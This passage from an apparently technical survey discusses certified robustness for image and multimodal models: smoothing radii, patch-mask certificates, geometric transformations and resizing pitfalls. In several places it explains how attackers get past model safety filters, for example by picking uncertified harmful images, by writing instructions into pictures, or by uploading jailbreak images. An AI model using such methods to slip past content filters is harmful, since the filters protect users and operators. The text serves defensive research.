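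| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | No |

A small ball best fits the first row, which is the row without an example. Attackers may prefer small changes because such changes are easier to deny, but they can try a larger change if a small one fails.

### Altering someone else's picture

Suppose someone tampers with a medical scan before a model reads it. The model receives only the altered scan, so the defender can't certify a ball around the original. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that a ball around the received scan works just as well if the defender knows a limit ε on the change. The original is then within ε of the received scan, so if the received scan has a certified radius of at least ε, both get the same decision. The system can act on such decisions and send all other scans to a person.

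Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that adversarial inputs can have certificates too, so a certificate doesn't reveal whether somebody has tampered with an input. Both claims are correct. If an attacker changes a picture's label by moving the picture a distance of 0.8, the altered picture's certified radius can't exceed 0.8, because the original has a different label and is 0.8 away. A defender who requires a radius of 1 will reject the altered picture, while one who accepts any positive radius may let it through. The protection therefore depends on ε, which the defender has to assume. It also fails if the model was already wrong about the original.

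This check has to run on every incoming picture. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for that and favour Lipschitz bounds. They also warn that an attacker can alter pictures just to make them fail the check, which makes the system less useful.

### Keeping known harmful material flagged

The certified ball also has a clean centre when a filter must recognise material its operator already knows. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who posts compromising pictures of a person to harass them. If the operator has the original picture, it can compute the certificate in advance, using as many noisy copies as it wants. The certificate then covers every later upload within the radius. The meme experiment by Delattre and colleagues fits this case, since it tests whether pairs that the filter flags stay flagged.

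The people who upload such material can make much larger changes, though, because the picture only has to stay recognisable. Viewers of an illegal boxing stream accept cropping, an added background or a recording filmed off a television screen.

An attacker who wants to get any objectionable picture past the filter, not a particular one, can also choose which picture to start from. Delattre and colleagues certified 38% of their pairs for three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5. If an attacker has five harmful pairs, each with an independent 38% chance of being certified, the chance that all five are certified is less than 1%, so the attacker can almost always start from an uncertified pair. The attacker may not even need to alter the picture, because some harmful pictures already get past the filter. Gilmer and colleagues call using such a picture the test set attack, and point out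 that every defence they surveyed is open to it because each makes some errors on ordinary test data.

### Supplying the whole picture

Spammers who put their message in an image design the image from scratch, so there is no clean version of it. The same is true of a chatbot user who uploads a picture to make the model comply with a harmful request. A certificate around the uploaded picture would guarantee only that similar pictures get the same decision, which may be the one the attacker wanted.

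The certificates that Seferis and colleagues computed for LLaVA prove that the model keeps refusing when somebody slightly alters a picture the experimenters chose. But a user can upload a completely different picture, and the certificates don't rule out that some such picture would make the model comply.

A guarantee for this case has to cover every possible picture. That is easy if the request is harmful without its picture, because a filter that reads only the text makes the same decision whatever the picture shows, so certificates for text apply. This approach does not work for requests that become harmful only in combination with a picture.

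### Instructions written in the image

Multimodal models can read text in images, so an attacker can write a misleading label or an instruction into the picture. Jain and colleagues describe hiding commands in images or sound as a way to take control of a model. Of the 65 studies they tabulate, 14 attack a model's control or instruction-following.

Adding legible writing to an image makes a large change in the ℓ2 norm. One small white letter on a black background may take 20 pixels, which changes 60 color values by 1 each, for a norm of 7.7. At the same contrast, an instruction that takes 2,000 pixels has a norm of 77. The average image radius that Delattre and colleagues certified was 3.99. If the same instruction is only 0.05 brighter than its background, its norm is 3.9. A certificate with a radius of 3.99 would therefore cover very faint writing, but not writing that a person would easily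 notice.

Defences against visible text are mostly empirical. *Dyslexify* (2025) identifies attention heads in CLIP's image encoder that pass on information about written words, and switches them off. This improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on pictures with misleading text and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu et al., 2026) reports that misleading text still works as an attack on CLIP and on larger multimodal models, and proposes a similar repair that doesn't require a search over labelled examples. Neither method provides a certificate.

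Both methods also make the model less able to use writing in images, which suits a classifier of skin photographs better than an assistant that has to read menus. A guarantee that text in the picture never changes the answer would be undesirable for the assistant, because it needs to read the text without obeying it, a distinction that cannot be expressed as a norm.

### Patches

A patch attack changes every pixel inside one small region, such as a sticker, and nothing outside it. In a 224×224-pixel image, a 32×32 square covers 2% of the area, but replacing it can produce a change with an ℓ2 length of 55, far outside any certified ball in the studies above. Separate certificates exist for patch attacks, and they work well on vision transformers.

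The main method masks parts of the picture. The defender chooses the masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks.

If an attacker adds a patch and the first mask hides it, the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier gives the correct label under every second mask. If the first mask misses the patch and the classifier gives a wrong label, one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label. The system therefore looks for a first mask whose label stays the same under all second masks, and returns that label.

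*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on ImageNet, all with the same vision transformer. VOT takes a vote over partial views of the picture, while PatchCURE and MRCert, the paper's own method, use masks. The table shows percentages of test pictures.

| Method | Correct without an attack | Certified, 16-pixel patch | Certified, 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 71.4 | 50.9 | 41.2 |
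| PatchCURE | 81.4 to 81.6 | 63.5 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 39.5 |

PatchCURE certifies the most pictures, but only when they are clean. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a patch changes the label of a certified picture, the patched version can never pass PatchCURE's check. The check requires the label to stay the same under every pair of masks, and masks that hide the patch change the label. PatchCURE still recovers the correct label but can't confirm it.

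MRCert also certifies patched pictures, using up to four masks. In a test on 500 pictures with 16-pixel patches, it recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the pictures that the attack caused the classifier to mislabel. With 32-pixel patches, the figure was 24.8%. PatchCURE scored zero at both sizes. MRCert can guarantee in advance, for 38.7% of clean pictures at 16 pixels and 15.6% at 32, that the picture and every patched version of it will get the correct label and a certificate. Processing ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

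A system that may raise an alarm instead of recovering the label can certify more pictures. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified detection on 70.1% of ImageNet pictures with a vision transformer against 32-pixel patches, compared with 64.9% for the best earlier methods. For pictures that contain several objects, *PatchDEMUX* (2025) reaches a certified average precision of 44.9%. Average precision combines how many of the objects a system finds with how many of its labels are right.

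*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, 75.5% on ImageNet for patches that cover 2% of the picture, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, an older method that uses pairs of masks. CertMask applies one mask at a time and places the masks so that exactly six of them hide any given patch. If the labels disagree, it returns a label that occurs exactly six times, or the most common label if no label does.

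The paper's theorems concern where to place the masks, and they don't seem to guarantee that the voting rule returns the correct label. If seven copies get the correct label, including the six without the patch, and the rest get the attacker's label, then no label occurs exactly six times. The rule then picks the most common label, which is the attacker's. A proof would have to rule this out, so the 75.5% isn't comparable with the other figures.

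One round of masks is enough for a safety filter that has to keep flagging a known picture. Suppose the filter flags the clean picture under each of 36 masks, and the system blocks any picture with at least one flagged masked copy. If someone adds a patch, the masked copy that hides it is identical to one the filter already flagged, so the system still blocks the picture. Erase-and-check uses the same reasoning and has the same risk of false alarms.

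### Rotation, scaling and several sensors

A person can hardly notice when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that the shift is a large change in any of the usual norms. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, it moves a 224 by 224 picture an ℓ2 distance of about 19. Small rotations and changes of scale also produce large distances, so an ℓ2 certificate doesn't cover them.

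Smoothing can certify such changes if the defender adds noise to the transformation instead of the pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev developed this approach in 2020. To certify against rotation, the defender turns the picture by random angles with a standard deviation of σ degrees and takes a vote. If rotations added up exactly, the certified angle would be σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 10 degrees and a lower bound on p_A of 0.976, it would be about 20 degrees. The number of pixels doesn't matter, because the attacker controls only the angle.

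In practice, turning a stored image by 5 degrees and then by 3 isn't quite the same as turning it by 8, because the software has to estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones after each rotation. Fischer and colleagues bound the resulting error and treat it as a small ℓ2 change that the classifier must withstand. Their strongest version gives a guarantee for each image, while weaker ones hold only for typical images or rely on a heuristic.

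Scale changes multiply rather than add, so the noise has to be added to the logarithm of the scale. With σ = 0.1 and the same p_A, the certificate would cover enlarging the picture by up to 22% or shrinking it by up to 18%, ignoring the same estimation error.

Delattre and colleagues cite COMMIT (Huang et al., 2025) as a method that certifies sensor-fusion systems, which combine several sensors, against geometric transformations. COMMIT doesn't cover changes to text.

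### One radius for many images

A model may receive several pictures at once, or a video as a series of frames. If the defender certifies the whole input with a single ℓ2 radius R, all the pictures share it. When an attacker changes each of m frames by a length of r, the squared lengths add up to mr², so the total length is r√m. The certificate therefore covers changes of up to

r = R/√m

in each frame. With 64 frames, this is one eighth of R. A radius of 3.99 would cover a change of 1.41 in each of eight frames or 0.50 in each of 64. It would also cover a change of 3.99 in one frame if the others stay the same.

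Similar frames can make up for this loss, just as redundant pixels let a larger image tolerate more noise. With m identical frames, σ and R could both be √m times as large. Frames from a fixed camera may come close to this gain. Unrelated photographs would not, because each contains details that the others lack. There are also few video attacks to compare such radii with, since only 4 of the 65 studies in the survey by Jain and colleagues target video.

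### Errors over many queries

Each smoothing certificate has a probability of up to α of being wrong. At the α = 0.01 that Delattre and colleagues use, a service that issues a million certificates should allow for 10,000 wrong ones. If an attacker can submit the same picture a hundred times and the service draws fresh noise each time, the chance of at least one wrong certificate can be as high as 63%.

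The defender can choose a smaller α. To keep the chance of even one error in a million certificates below 1%, α has to be 10⁻⁸. The table shows how lowering α affects the radius under majority vote when all noisy copies agree.

| α | Wrong certificates to allow for in a million | Radius with 100 copies | Radius with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.70σ | 3.31σ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.50σ | 3.20σ |
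| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 0.96σ | 2.90σ |

With 10,000 copies, lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁸ reduces the radius by only 9%. With 100 copies, which Seferis and colleagues suggest to save computation, the same change reduces it by 36%. A wrong certificate tends to overstate the radius only slightly, so many of these errors would not help an attacker.

### Before or after resizing

Most systems resize and crop a picture before the model reads it, so the meaning of a certificate depends on where in this process the defender draws the ball. Suppose the software shrinks a photograph from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging blocks of 10 by 10. Averaging reduces the length of any change at least tenfold, so a certified radius of 1 in the small picture guarantees a radius of 10 in the original.

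Some software instead keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 99. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can control the model's entire input by changing 1% of the photograph. Such a change has the same length in the small picture as in the original, so a radius of 1 in the small picture guarantees only a radius of 1 in the original.

Cropping a fixed region is harmless because removing pixels can't make a change larger. But if the software chooses the region by detecting a face, a slight change to the photograph might move the crop. The model would then receive a very different picture, possibly far outside the ball.

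The units of the radius can also change, because many models rescale pixel values before the first layer. If a model divides pixel values by 0.25, a radius of 1 measured after rescaling is 0.25 on the original scale from 0 to 1.

As with sound waves, the defender can avoid all these problems by adding the noise to the input as it arrives. The certificate then covers the file the attacker can change.

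Interpreting patch sizes requires the same care. Zhou and colleagues resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before measuring the patch, so a patch 32 pixels wide in their results corresponds to 320 pixels in a 2,240-pixel-wide photograph.

### The dispute over small balls

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may amount to "security theater". A user who hears that a model has guaranteed robustness may drop other precautions, although the guarantee covers only one kind of change and doesn't mean the decision is right. They describe a classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75, which can certify every input but is useless. They also warn that attackers can use certified radii to work out where not to search, and recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access to the model.

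Robustness inside a ball may also not extend beyond it. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with what was then the best defence, which had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also made it misclassify the digit, after a median of six attempts.

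Mangal and colleagues defend small balls as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails under changes nobody can see is unlikely to withstand larger ones. They cite evidence that training against small changes can improve robustness to other kinds. This evidence conflicts with the digit experiment, so the benefit probably depends on the task and the kind of change. They also argue that nobody can formally define which pictures mean the same thing to a person. A second model could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once.

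The best argument for certificates is that certified accuracy on clean test data is a guaranteed minimum for accuracy under attack, as long as the attacker stays within the certified radius and the clean inputs in deployment resemble the test data. Attack tests offer no such minimum, and Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with part of their paper. He thinks the total number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Adversarial changes to clean pictures often meet these conditions. He suggests choosing a defence based on how often attacks are likely to occur.

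In tests by Malik and colleagues, for example, their more robust image encoder lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about unaltered pictures from 54.6% to 51.9% but raised its accuracy under attack from zero to 25.9%. By these figures, the encoder is the better choice if attackers alter more than about 9% of the pictures. A stronger attack could lower the 25.9% and raise this break-even point, whereas a certified figure would not change.

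Small balls are most useful where the operator controls the other conditions. For a filter with a list of known pictures, those pictures are the clean centres, and the operator can add patch or rotation certificates for expected changes. A fixed camera always takes pictures of the same size and processes them the same way, so the operator can collect clean views and certify them in advance.

With a fixed microphone, the square of the ℓ2 norm is proportional to the energy of the added sound, so an operator who knows how loud an outsider can be at the microphone can calculate the radius the system needs. For the ten-second speech recording in the earlier example, the certificate covered sounds at least 46 decibels quieter than the speech. A whisper is only about 30 decibels quieter, so it would be outside the ball.
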